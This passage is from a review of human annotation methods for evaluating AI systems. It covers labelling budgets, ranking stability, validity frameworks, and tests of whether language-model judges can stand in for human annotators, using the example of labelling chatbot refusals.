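|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 49 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 7.3 points | 4.9 points |

Even when each item gets only one label, the labeling requires more than one annotator. If one person labeled all 1,000 items, that person's strictness would affect every label, and adding items wouldn't reduce that error.

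Several studies support rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that rated each document once with studies that rated half as many documents twice. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for large budgets, though only under particular assumptions about comparing two options.

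*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few votes predict those of a whole panel. Spreading a budget of votes evenly across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget settings tested, and the advantage was significant at 14. The value of extra votes on the same item fell quickly. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional conversations, the first extra vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

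Other studies found that more labels per item were better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between systems more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. Later research by the same group extended this to categories such as "toxic" and found that 1,000 labels or fewer in total can be enough if each item has more than ten.

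Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, improved the method by tracking who gave each label. They repeatedly drew items and annotators from real datasets to simulate two systems. One system answered like people from the dataset, and the other did the same except that 30% of its answers were random. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the two systems apart.

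| Measure | DICES (safety of conversations) | Stanford toxicity dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between distributions | 1,000 labels, 100 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 labels, 100 per item | 1,000 labels, 10 per item |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 2,500 labels, 1 per item |
| F1 against the majority label | 2,500 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 1 per item |

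Measures that compare distributions needed more labels per item, but often fewer labels in total. Taking into account which annotator gave each label raised the number of labels needed. On the toxicity data, where the same people labelled batches of 20 comments, that number rose from 500 to 2,500 when accuracy was the measure. A strict person is strict throughout a batch, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 labels from different people.

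These simulations probably understate how many items an evaluation needs. At 100 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations. That was enough because the worse system's flaw was spread at random across all its outputs. A real system might fail only on, say, questions about drug doses for children, and ten conversations could easily include none of those. The simulated systems also gave as many labels per item as the people did, so adding labels per item made both the systems' and the people's distributions more precise. If a system outputs exact probabilities, adding labels would make only the people's distributions more precise.

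Whether to collect more items or more labels per item depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Estimating an overall rate or ranking by average quality calls for many items with few labels each, from many different people. A claim about how people divide over particular items requires many labels on those items. An evaluator who needs both can collect one or two labels for most items and many for a random subset.

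Some budgets are too small however the evaluator divides them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) considers tests in which people choose between two systems' answers. If one system wins with probability 0.5 + δ, the evaluator needs about 2.63/δ² judgements to detect the difference. A system that wins 56% of the time requires 731 judgements, but typically 500 or fewer are available for a pair of chatbots. When the budget is too small, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the systems are equally good.

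The paper suggests estimating δ from a pilot study, and its example uses 50 judgements. But a win rate of 56% from 50 judgements has a standard error of seven percentage points, which is larger than the six-point advantage. A pilot of that size can show that a difference is probably not huge, but it can't show whether 731 judgements are enough or several thousand are needed.

### Do the rankings stay the same?

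Developers often care more about which system is best than about exact scores. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking as stable if it stays the same when the evaluator uses only a random subset of the annotators. Majority votes can be unstable because one person can change an item's label. If one of the six people who called reply B a refusal dropped out and another switched to "partly answers", the majority label would also become "partly answers", and B's whole contribution to a system's score would change.

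STABLEVAL, their method, avoids this sudden change in three steps:

1. It assumes that each response has a hidden level of correctness, and estimates the probability of each level together with every annotator's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene did.
2. It keeps those probabilities instead of choosing the most likely level. A response gets credit in proportion to them, for example 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for incorrect.
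3. It averages the credit over all of a system's responses.

The main test used MT-Bench, in which 65 people had compared answers from six language models. Judgements were unanimous for only 16.6% of the responses. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of annotators and measured how much each model's rank varied. The average standard deviation in rank was 0.259 places for majority vote, 0.223 for Dawid and Skene's method and 0.197 for STABLEVAL. With all the annotators, STABLEVAL ranked the six models in the same order as majority vote.

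The advantage didn't extend to the other three datasets. On ConvAbuse, which covers abuse of chatbots, and QAGS, which covers the accuracy of summaries, all three methods gave perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset had only two systems to rank, and their scores were far apart. On MSLR, a set of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the other two methods (0.587 places against 0.503).

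In simulations with known answers, Dawid and Skene's method usually estimated the systems' scores most accurately. Its rankings were as stable as STABLEVAL's at every number of labels per item tested. With only three labels per item, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than majority vote's. The evidence supports modelling annotators when they disagree a lot and there are enough labels, but gives little reason to prefer STABLEVAL to Dawid and Skene's method.

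Bonagiri and colleagues present STABLEVAL as a way to treat disagreement as a signal, but it still infers a hidden label. The earlier example of Dawid and Skene's method assumed that every annotator is 80% accurate. Under the same assumption, if "refuses" earns full credit and "partly answers" earns half, STABLEVAL would score reply B at 0.99, because the hidden label it infers is almost certainly "refuses". Averaging the scores from the ten people's own labels gives 0.80. For reply C, STABLEVAL would give 0.85, while the average is 0.55.

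The hidden label also fits MT-Bench awkwardly. People said which of two answers they preferred, and the researchers converted wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect", but an answer can lose to an excellent rival without being incorrect. Other conversions left the ranking almost unchanged, with only the top two models swapping places in one of them. The choice of conversion matters more to anyone who reads the scores as measures of correctness.

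A ranking can be stable because people with unusual views have little influence on it. If a few annotators consistently see refusals differently from the rest, the model treats them as inaccurate and gives their labels less weight. Leaving them out then changes little, so the ranking is more stable but doesn't describe what people think any better. The plain average of everyone's labels would have been a useful comparison, because it also avoids the sudden jumps of a majority vote and doesn't require the evaluator to assume that anyone was wrong. If one of the ten people changes their label for B from "refuses" to "partly answers", the average moves only from 0.80 to 0.75.

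## Arguing for validity without a correct label

Even if a second group of annotators reproduced the label distribution of every reply, the labels might not measure refusals. Evaluators need separate evidence of validity, which is how far the labels capture the intended concept.

The usual check is accuracy against gold labels. Suppose two researchers agree on gold labels for which of 100 replies are refusals, and a new annotator matches 95 of them. The new annotator probably understood the task as the researchers did. But the researchers' labels are measurements too, and matching them can't show that the researchers had a good definition of refusal. If the researchers overlooked replies that politely answer a different question, an annotator who makes the same mistake can still score 100%.

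Finding better gold labels doesn't remove the problem of showing validity, because somebody still has to show that those labels are valid. Harvey and colleagues point out that evaluators wouldn't need annotators if they knew the true answer for every item. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that checking against labelled data uses "a single, very narrow definition of validity".

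Past a certain point, higher accuracy can be a bad sign. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that developers who keep pushing a model towards human labels on ambiguous tasks risk fitting it to the labellers' noise and biases. Some image classifiers similarly learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's makers preferred. To estimate how much accuracy is realistic, Xu, Liu and colleagues have two more qualified people label a sample using the model's instructions, then count how often those people's labels differ from the gold labels.

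### From a word to a label

Social scientists have long measured concepts that have no answer key, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It distinguishes the broad idea behind a word, an explicit definition of it (the "systematized concept"), the instruments that produce labels, and the labels themselves. For "refuses", an evaluator would go through four steps:

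1. Define the concept. In ordinary speech, a refusal can mean saying no, withholding information, stalling or changing the subject. The evaluator might settle on "the reply withholds the information the user asked for, whatever it says about doing so". The definition also has to name things people can observe, such as whether the reply contains a dose.
2. Turn it into a question. This step covers the instructions, the answer options, the choice of annotators and the rule for combining their answers. "Does this reply refuse, partly answer or answer?" is only one possible question.
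3. Apply it. The ten annotators label replies A to D. The evaluator also has to decide which replies to include, because four borderline ones can't show how often a system refuses in general.
4. Examine the result. The evaluator asks whether the labels behave as labels of refusals should, and returns to an earlier step if they don't.

Keeping the first two steps apart helps explain reply D. Its annotators may have split because the evaluator never chose between the stated refusal and the content. Or the evaluator may have chosen, but written a question that didn't convey the choice. Rewording the question would fix only the second problem. Separating the steps also lets more people take part, since patients can argue about what a refusal is without understanding the scoring code.

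According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test for it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowd workers and a loose definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have decided differently from one another.

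Descriptive annotation deliberately leaves such decisions to the annotators. The evaluator still needs an explicit definition, but it defines a measure of people's judgments, such as "the share of adult patients who would say this reply refuses".

### Five sources of annotation problems

Harvey and colleagues apply the same framework to annotation in general. They reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They add a fifth source of disagreement, the annotator's identity, to the four described earlier. They distinguish the sources because labels that look equally bad may need different remedies. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to medical replies.

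| Source | Problem | Suggested remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give feedback or filter them | Someone confuses B with another reply |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the label | Improve the instructions or refine the labels | The form doesn't say whether D's opening or its content matters |
| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | Reprocess or filter the data | The form cuts a reply off before the dose |
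| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or refine the labels | People differ over how much help amounts to an answer |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the label | Filter annotators | A chatbot fills in a survey of patients' views |

A label from a chatbot is a problem in a survey of patients even if a patient would have chosen the same label, because the survey is supposed to record what patients think.

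Choosing the wrong remedy can also hurt people. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions are unclear or the items unanswerable, and rejecting the annotators does not fix either problem.

The remedy for subjectivity makes sense only in prescriptive annotation, since in descriptive annotation personal judgement is what the evaluator wants to measure.

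To tell the sources of disagreement apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot be annotated" option, which separates impossible items from ambiguous instructions, and measuring test-retest consistency, which separates ambiguity from subjectivity. The second has weaker support because Abercrombie and colleagues tried and failed to validate a similar method. Asking annotators for their reasons would probably be more informative.

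The interviews suggest why few projects go beyond measuring agreement. Seven of the ten participants had calculated it. Participants often felt they needed high agreement for outsiders to accept their labels, although several said it didn't make the labels correct. One described a gap between what reviewers consider good enough and what researchers should be doing. Because the interviews covered only ten researchers, all based in North America, they can't show how common this attitude is.

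### Evidence for a label that people apply differently

Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence about validity, and Harvey and colleagues discuss how annotation projects could collect it. Most of the tests used to gather it are familiar from psychology, but they need some changes when each item's result is a spread of labels.

Eight of Harvey and colleagues' participants had checked face validity by reading some of the labels to see whether they looked right. When a reviewer does this for reply B, it is more useful to ask whether a sensible person could give each label for the annotator's reason than to ask which label the reviewer would have chosen. This check is weak evidence, because the reviewer may share the annotators' assumptions, but it takes little effort. Harvey and colleagues recommend publishing the results of such checks, which researchers rarely do.

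A measure has content validity if the definition and the question cover the whole concept and nothing else. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a measure can fail. It can miss part of the concept, as a question about refusal would if it left out replies that change the subject. It can also pick up something irrelevant, for example if people label a reply "refuses" because its tone is cold.

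Evaluators can look for both faults by asking outsiders what is missing or doesn't belong. Wallach and colleagues imagine a list of ways text can demean social groups, and suggest that members of those groups might notice one the list omits, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". A participant in Harvey and colleagues' study asked people who knew the relevant theories to rate each label for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. The answer options need the same scrutiny, since the annotators of D had no label for a reply that declines and then answers.

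A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other good measures of the same concept. For example, the evaluator could ask a second group whether each user got what they asked for. If "refuses" means withholding information, few people in the second group should say yes for replies that many annotators label "refuses". The comparison should use the share of annotators who chose each label rather than the majority label.

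Small samples will lower the measured correlation. If both measures are as noisy as the shares from ten annotators with a kappa of 0.15, even a perfect underlying correlation would be measured as about 0.65.

Comparing labels from existing datasets is often harder, because researchers need to know how each dataset defined its labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of language datasets annotated for negation, a third of which had no guidelines.

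Discriminant validity requires that labels not follow some other concept too closely. To test this, an evaluator could delete the opening apology from reply D, leave the dose in place, and have new annotators label the edited version. Suppose "refuses" fell from five votes in ten to one. How to interpret that drop depends on the definition from the first step. If the label is supposed to measure withheld information, the drop is evidence against its validity, because the information hasn't changed. If the label is supposed to measure whether a reply comes across as a refusal, the drop is expected.

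Harvey and colleagues also describe research in which models could identify the annotators who had written the examples in tests of language understanding. They take this to indicate poor discriminant validity, since those tests weren't meant to contain information about annotators. In descriptive annotation, this isn't necessarily a problem. If the same five people always judge replies by their content, a model could recognise them from their labels, and the evaluator would learn something about how people judge. It is a problem if the strictest annotators label most of one system's replies and the evaluator blames the system for the extra refusals.

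Labels have predictive validity if they predict something outside the labelling task. The share of annotators who say "refuses" might predict how many users ask the same question again. Individual labels allow a more precise test of whether someone who labels D "refuses" is more likely to rephrase the request than someone who labels it "answers". A majority label doesn't allow this test because it is the same for both people.

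Some of Harvey and colleagues' participants considered labels valid if they could be used to train an accurate model. But if a model predicts further labels from the same annotators, that shows only that the labels follow a pattern. Labels can also be tested by whether they help to predict some other outcome, but that outcome has to match the concept the labels are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues mention a project in which annotators labelled people's emotions from moment to moment in videos. The project team judged these labels by whether they helped to predict broader outcomes, such as whether a person was generally sad. Harvey and colleagues recommend specifying the prediction in advance.

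The remaining kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurements. A developer who rewards a chatbot for a low refusal rate may get one that answers dangerous questions, or one that still withholds the information but no longer apologises. Wallach and colleagues note that a filter for demeaning text could block replies to members of the groups it should protect when they ask for help writing about their own experiences. When annotators are divided, a filter has to act on one reading, so the evaluator should check who is harmed by its mistakes.

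Researchers disagree about whether consequences belong under validity. Messick includes them but opposes treating them as a separate type of validity. He treats harm caused by a flawed measure as a measurement problem, and harm that follows from an accurate one as a problem of social policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it in a certain way. Keeping these concerns separate is practical for labels. If annotators correctly identify refusals but the developer's target encourages dangerous answers, the developer should change the target, not the labels.

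### Rival accounts of validity

Researchers can accept all these tests and still disagree about what makes a label valid. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, validation research should study how the attribute produces the result, instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

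Messick says that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and depends on how well evidence and theory support that interpretation and the actions based on it. He uses "score" broadly enough to include labels. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, develops this view into an argument whose steps each need support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For reply B, the evaluator would have to show that:

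- the four people who chose "partly answers" meant it (scoring);
- other annotators would divide in much the same way (generalisation);
- patients who see the reply in real use would react like annotators reading a form (extrapolation);
- this is a good enough reason to change the chatbot (decision).

Under a third account, labels are valid if they faithfully record what a stated population judges. This account fits descriptive annotation most directly. The three accounts lead to different readings of the even split on D.

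| Account | "Refuses" is valid if | What the split on D means |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | being a refusal is a real property of replies and causes people to choose the label | Something other than that property separates the two camps, since all ten people read the same reply |
| Interpretive | evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the label | The labels don't support "D is a refusal" but do support "readers are divided about D" |
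| Descriptive | the labels match the judgements of the stated population | The population is divided, if the annotators represent it |

The accounts are more compatible than they appear in the table. A person's judgement exists and normally causes the label they choose, so descriptive labels can satisfy the causal definition if the attribute being measured is the judgement rather than a property of the reply. "Half of patients see a refusal in D" is also an interpretation, so Kane would ask for evidence for it. The accounts conflict mainly when an evaluator uses people's labels to make a claim about the reply itself.

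*The end of construct validity* objects that the interpretive view, which defines validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, has absurd consequences. Scientists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. On the interpretive view, measurements of phlogiston were valid until somebody refuted the theory. A defender could reply that the interpretation was justified then and isn't now, which is not absurd. The dispute is about whether "valid" should mean justified or true.

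The causal account requires the attribute to exist, which is hard to establish for many concepts. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben raises this problem for abilities such as reasoning in language models. He also finds that the interpretive account does too little to help researchers work out what a concept means. He prefers an idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other concepts and to observable things.

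A network for refusals might include the expectations that they leave users without information, lead users to ask again, and occur more often with dangerous requests. Convergent, discriminant and predictive tests check such connections. Freiesleben reports Borsboom's objection that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone. The network for "refuses" may indeed be too loose to show whether D belongs in it.

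The descriptive account avoids these difficulties by claiming less. It also can't show that a population has misunderstood what it is judging.

### Agreement on a shared misreading

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, the communication researchers van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) criticise their field's habit of treating consensus as ground truth. They identify three assumptions behind this habit: a text has one correct interpretation, disagreement means invalid measurement, and consensus guarantees a valid reading. The third assumption can fail when annotators agree about an ambiguous text only because they have similar backgrounds, a problem the paper calls "annotator sample bias".

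Annotators can also agree on a wrong reading. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which people and ChatGPT rated transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Correlations between the people's ratings and the model's ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, but neither had a correlation much above 0.12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. Both the people and the model took negative language as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

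This is only one study, and the agreement was low. Exchanging contact details is also an imperfect sign of attraction, since it depends on both people and they may do it out of politeness. Still, the shared mistake about negative language can explain why the raters agreed more with each other than with the outcome, and hiring more raters with the same beliefs would not have exposed the mistake.

A bad definition can produce the same result with much higher agreement. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of measuring students' engagement by whether they raise their hands. Annotators will rarely disagree about a raised hand, but they will consistently miss students who are quietly following the lesson.

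Suppose a fifth medical reply opens with an apology and then gives the dose in a prescriber's abbreviation that none of the ten annotators can read. All ten label it "refuses". If the label means that the reply withholds the dose, they are all wrong, as a pharmacist could quickly show. But if the evaluator wants to know how patients see the reply, the labels may be exactly right, and a pharmacist's label would be less useful. The annotators agree perfectly in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether the label is right, and at least some unanimous items deserve a check by someone with different knowledge.

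### One word for two concepts

The opposite problem arises when annotators give different labels because they are answering different questions. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compare four sets of instructions that researchers use to identify protests in text.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest by one person | No, requires "a large number" | No, requires at least three | Implicitly included | Included |
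| Violence by protesters | Riots included | Excluded | Riots are a subclass | Included |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | A subclass of protest | Not recorded, for lack of resources |

A report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" would therefore get different gold labels under different instructions. Halterman and Keith say none of the definitions is more accurate than the others, because each suits a different purpose. An annotator could score 100% under ACLED's rules and still produce labels that are useless to someone studying riots.

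Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show what happens when researchers leave such a choice open. In the simulation, peaceful protests slightly increased an outcome, such as votes against the government, and violent events strongly reduced it. The researcher wanted to estimate the effect of peaceful protests. Halterman and Keith generated 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 noisier labels from a simulated language model, then combined them with a statistical method that corrects for the model's errors. They repeated this 250 times.

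The estimates were right on average when the instructions excluded violence, and a more accurate model only made them more precise. When the instructions didn't mention violence, the estimates were wrong on average, however accurate the model was. The size of the error depends on the effects that Halterman and Keith chose, but the problem is general because the correction method treats the expert labels as the truth and so can't remove an error that the experts share.

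Halterman and Keith's tests for good instructions include one that two experts working separately should agree almost perfectly. The simulation also shows a weakness in this test, because the simulated experts followed the incomplete instructions without error, so any two of them would have agreed completely. A second test is that specialists should agree on which aspects of the concept the instructions must address. Only this second test could catch the missing rule about violence.

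They restrict their argument to tasks that have one right label once the instructions are complete. Van der Velden and colleagues found a similar problem on a more interpretive task, in experiments with about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants read sentences about political parties and said whether each party was in favour, against or taking no stance. Some sentences stated a clear position, like Democrats wanting a tax on carbon emissions. Others were vague, like Democrats saying carbon emissions policy "should be implemented differently".

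Nearly everyone read the clear sentences correctly, but most people saw a stance in the vague ones. These answers are mistakes under a strict linguistic definition, because the vague sentences give no direction. Many of these answers are acceptable under a looser definition that lets readers use what they know about the party. Van der Velden and colleagues had planned to use only the strict definition and added the looser one later. They consider the looser one potentially more useful for research on how news affects readers.

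They had expected people's politics to matter, but the evidence is mixed. Ideological distance from the party had practically no overall effect on whether people identified its position correctly. On vague sentences, it made a difference of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, but in opposite directions in the two countries. Replacing the party's name with "X" only slightly reduced the share of people who read a stance into a vague sentence, from 85% to 80%. The choice of definition changed the number of errors far more than ideological distance or hiding the party's name did.

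Reply D's annotators may also have disagreed because they were using two definitions of "refuses". An evaluator can test this by adding a reply that does the reverse, promising to help and then giving no useful information.

| How the person judges | Reply D: declines, then gives the dose | Reverse reply: promises help, gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By the stated position | refuses | answers |
| By the content | answers | refuses |
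| Sees refusals everywhere | refuses | refuses |

If the annotators hold two different concepts, those who say "refuses" about D should tend to say "answers" about the reverse reply. If they share one concept and some are stricter, the strict ones should say "refuses" more often about both. The evaluator would need to know who gave each label, and would need several such pairs because people are inconsistent about unclear items.

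If the test finds two concepts, the evaluator should ask about each separately, and all ten people might then agree on both answers. Pita proposes a similar method for language models. It breaks a concept into parts, finds evidence in the text for each, and combines the results by a stated rule. The original question is still useful if the evaluator wants to know how people use the word "refuses". People's direct judgements can differ from the result of combining their answers about features, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with rule violations.

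### Can a descriptive label be wrong?

If annotators only report how a reply strikes them, a critic could object that no label can be wrong. The evaluator could then defend any result by saying that it reflects what people judged.

The objection is correct in one case. If an attentive person understands the question and honestly reports that D seems like a refusal to them, the other nine labels don't show that they are wrong. But evaluators nearly always claim more than that, and Kane's principle is that more ambitious claims need more support. Each of these claims about reply B could be false even if the one before it is true.

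| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| This annotator chose "partly answers" | A recording error |
| This annotator judged B to be a partial answer | They misclicked, misread B or misunderstood the question |
| About 40% of patients would judge B that way | The annotators were too few or too unlike patients |
| About 40% of patients would learn something useful from B | People think a reply helped them when it didn't |

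Annotators sometimes discover such mistakes themselves. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators rejected about 15% of their own labels, so those labels were wrong by the annotators' own standards.

The critic would have a point about an evaluator who reports that a chatbot "refuses 62.5% of the time" and, when challenged, says that this is just how the annotators felt. That reply defends only the claims at the top of the table, but readers will have understood the figure as a claim closer to the bottom. To avoid this, evaluators can state in advance what they are claiming and what result would count against it. For D, one such result would be finding that people who said "refuses" were no more likely than the others to ask the question again.

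## Using language models as annotators or judges

Collecting ten labels for every reply is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model instead. If they want one label per reply under a written rule, they can check how often the model's labels match those of people who apply the rule carefully. But a single label of "refuses" for reply B shows very little about how people divide over it, even though most annotators chose that label. Measuring that division requires a distribution of labels, and the distributions that language models can produce don't come from sampling people.

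### Repeated answers, panels and stated probabilities

When an evaluator asks one model the same question many times, the spread of its answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random each answer is. At a temperature of zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time, so B would be 100% one label. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers, but no temperature is equivalent to asking ten patients.

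The evaluator can also ask several models and count their votes. The votes measure how much the models disagree with each other, which depends on how their developers trained them. Developers often train different models on similar text.

An evaluator can also ask one model for probabilities, but the wording of the question matters. "How likely is it that this reply is a refusal?" is about the reply, while "What share of patients would call this a refusal?" is about how people would judge it. A model could answer 98% to the first and 60% to the second, and the two answers would not conflict.

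Any of these distributions might resemble people's, but the evaluator needs labels from people to check. More labels from a random sample of people improve the estimate of how that population would answer, while more answers from a model only improve the estimate of that model's own distribution.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested stated probabilities from three models on news sentences and online comments that several people had labelled. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to people's vote shares than the model's single most likely label was. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.130 for the probabilities and 0.259 for the single label. This is a weak test of the probabilities, because a single label is always far from the votes of a divided group. Among sentences to which a model had given the same label, a higher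 probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that label when it was "factual" or "writer's opinion", but Wang and Li found no such trend for "mixed".

They don't assume that the probabilities match people's, and they recommend correcting them with human labels. Suppose a model's average probability of a refusal is 70% across all replies, but on a random sample that people also labelled, its average is eight points above the people's refusal rate. The corrected estimate is 62%. Wang and Li used this kind of correction to estimate how labels differ between sources, such as left-wing and centrist news outlets. Probabilities gave smaller errors than single labels for all nine combinations of model and dataset with the correction, but for only five without it.

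### Thirty-two judges and two to four people

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* converts the votes of a panel of models into an equivalent number of people. The researchers used 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, where every item has 100 human labels. The models gave one label per item at a temperature of zero. The researchers measured the squared distance between the panel's vote shares and the human vote shares.

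The conversion uses the earlier formula for sampling error, in which *m* random people have an expected squared distance of $(1-\sum_k p_k^2)/m$ from the true shares. For reply B, the numerator is 0.48. If 88% of a panel says "refuses" and 12% says "partly answers", both shares are 28 points off, so the panel's squared distance is about 0.16. The expected squared distance for three random people is also 0.48/3 = 0.16, so the panel is about as accurate as three random people on B. For a whole dataset, the researchers averaged the numerator over all items and divided it by the panel's average squared distance.

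| | MNLI pairs | SNLI pairs | Story items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average squared error | 0.197 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Equivalent number of human labels per item | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Projected limit as similar judges are added | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The panel's error was smallest on the story items, but the panel was worth fewer people there than on the SNLI pairs. People agree more about the stories, so even a few human labels give a good estimate. On a set of 1,000 online comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 people at judging toxicity.

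More judges barely help because their errors overlap. If *w* is the average squared error of a single judge and *c* measures how much two judges' errors overlap on average, the expected error of *k* judges from the pool is

$$\mathcal{E}_k = c + \frac{w-c}{k}$$

Adding more people drawn at random shrinks the error towards zero, because their *c* is zero, but adding more models shrinks it only to *c*. If every judge called reply B a refusal, the panel would have a squared error of 0.32 and be equivalent to 1.5 people, whether it had five judges or 5,000. The researchers project that going from 32 judges to 64 would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person.

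Part of the shortfall probably comes from making each model choose one label. If 32 models each predicted the 6/4 split on B perfectly, all of them would still answer "refuses" when asked for the best label. Panels that gave probabilities might do better, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

The equivalence also applies only to individual items. Random people's errors tend to cancel out over many items, but a panel's may not. On the MNLI pairs, about 11% of the panel's squared error was a constant bias, equivalent to moving about ten percentage points from one label to another on every item. Two or three random people per item would estimate the overall label shares for 1,000 items to within about two percentage points. The panel had almost no such bias on the story items.

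Choosing judges whose errors differ helped more than adding judges. The researchers started with the five most accurate models on the MNLI pairs and replaced two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The new panel was worth about 2.5 people, slightly more than all 32 models. But they chose and tested the panel on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Varied errors alone also don't guarantee that a panel will match the distribution of people's labels. The full panel resembled 4.2 to 6.5 people on a measure of how varied the judges' errors are, but it was worth well below that at estimating the share of people who chose each label.

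### The alternative annotator test

Many evaluators have a more modest question, which is whether a model would do as well as the next person they might hire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each item, the evaluator calculates how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
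3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the greater cost of human labels.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
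6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, with an allowance of 0.1, a model with a share of 0.80 counts as ahead of a person with 0.85, provided there are enough items to rule out chance. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt.

A model can pass this test without reflecting how annotators disagree. Suppose it labels all four medical replies "refuses". On B, if the left-out annotator said "partly answers", six of the other nine agree with the model and only three with that annotator. If the left-out annotator said "refuses", the result is a tie. The same holds for the other three replies, so the model never loses a comparison. A model that said "refuses" on B only 60% of the time would reflect the annotators better, but it would sometimes lose.

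The test also judges correctness by the annotators' collective answers, which Calderon and colleagues use as an approximation because they assume that no gold labels are available. If none of the annotators can read a prescriber's abbreviation, a model that reads it correctly will score worse than all of them. Careless annotators are also easier for a model to beat. So the earlier precautions about recruiting annotators and hiding a model's suggestions from them matter here too.

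### Testing without shared annotators

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by comparing agreement within small groups of labels. A computer draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the process many times. If α is the agreement among people, the model passes when the data show, at the 5% significance level, that

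$$\alpha_{\text{with model}} > \alpha - 0.1\,(1-\alpha)$$

If alpha among people is 0.6, for example, the replacement may lower it by up to 0.04. In simulations with known right answers and 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate models did. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended heavily on the task. One image dataset came with correct labels, and people were about 94% accurate on it. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

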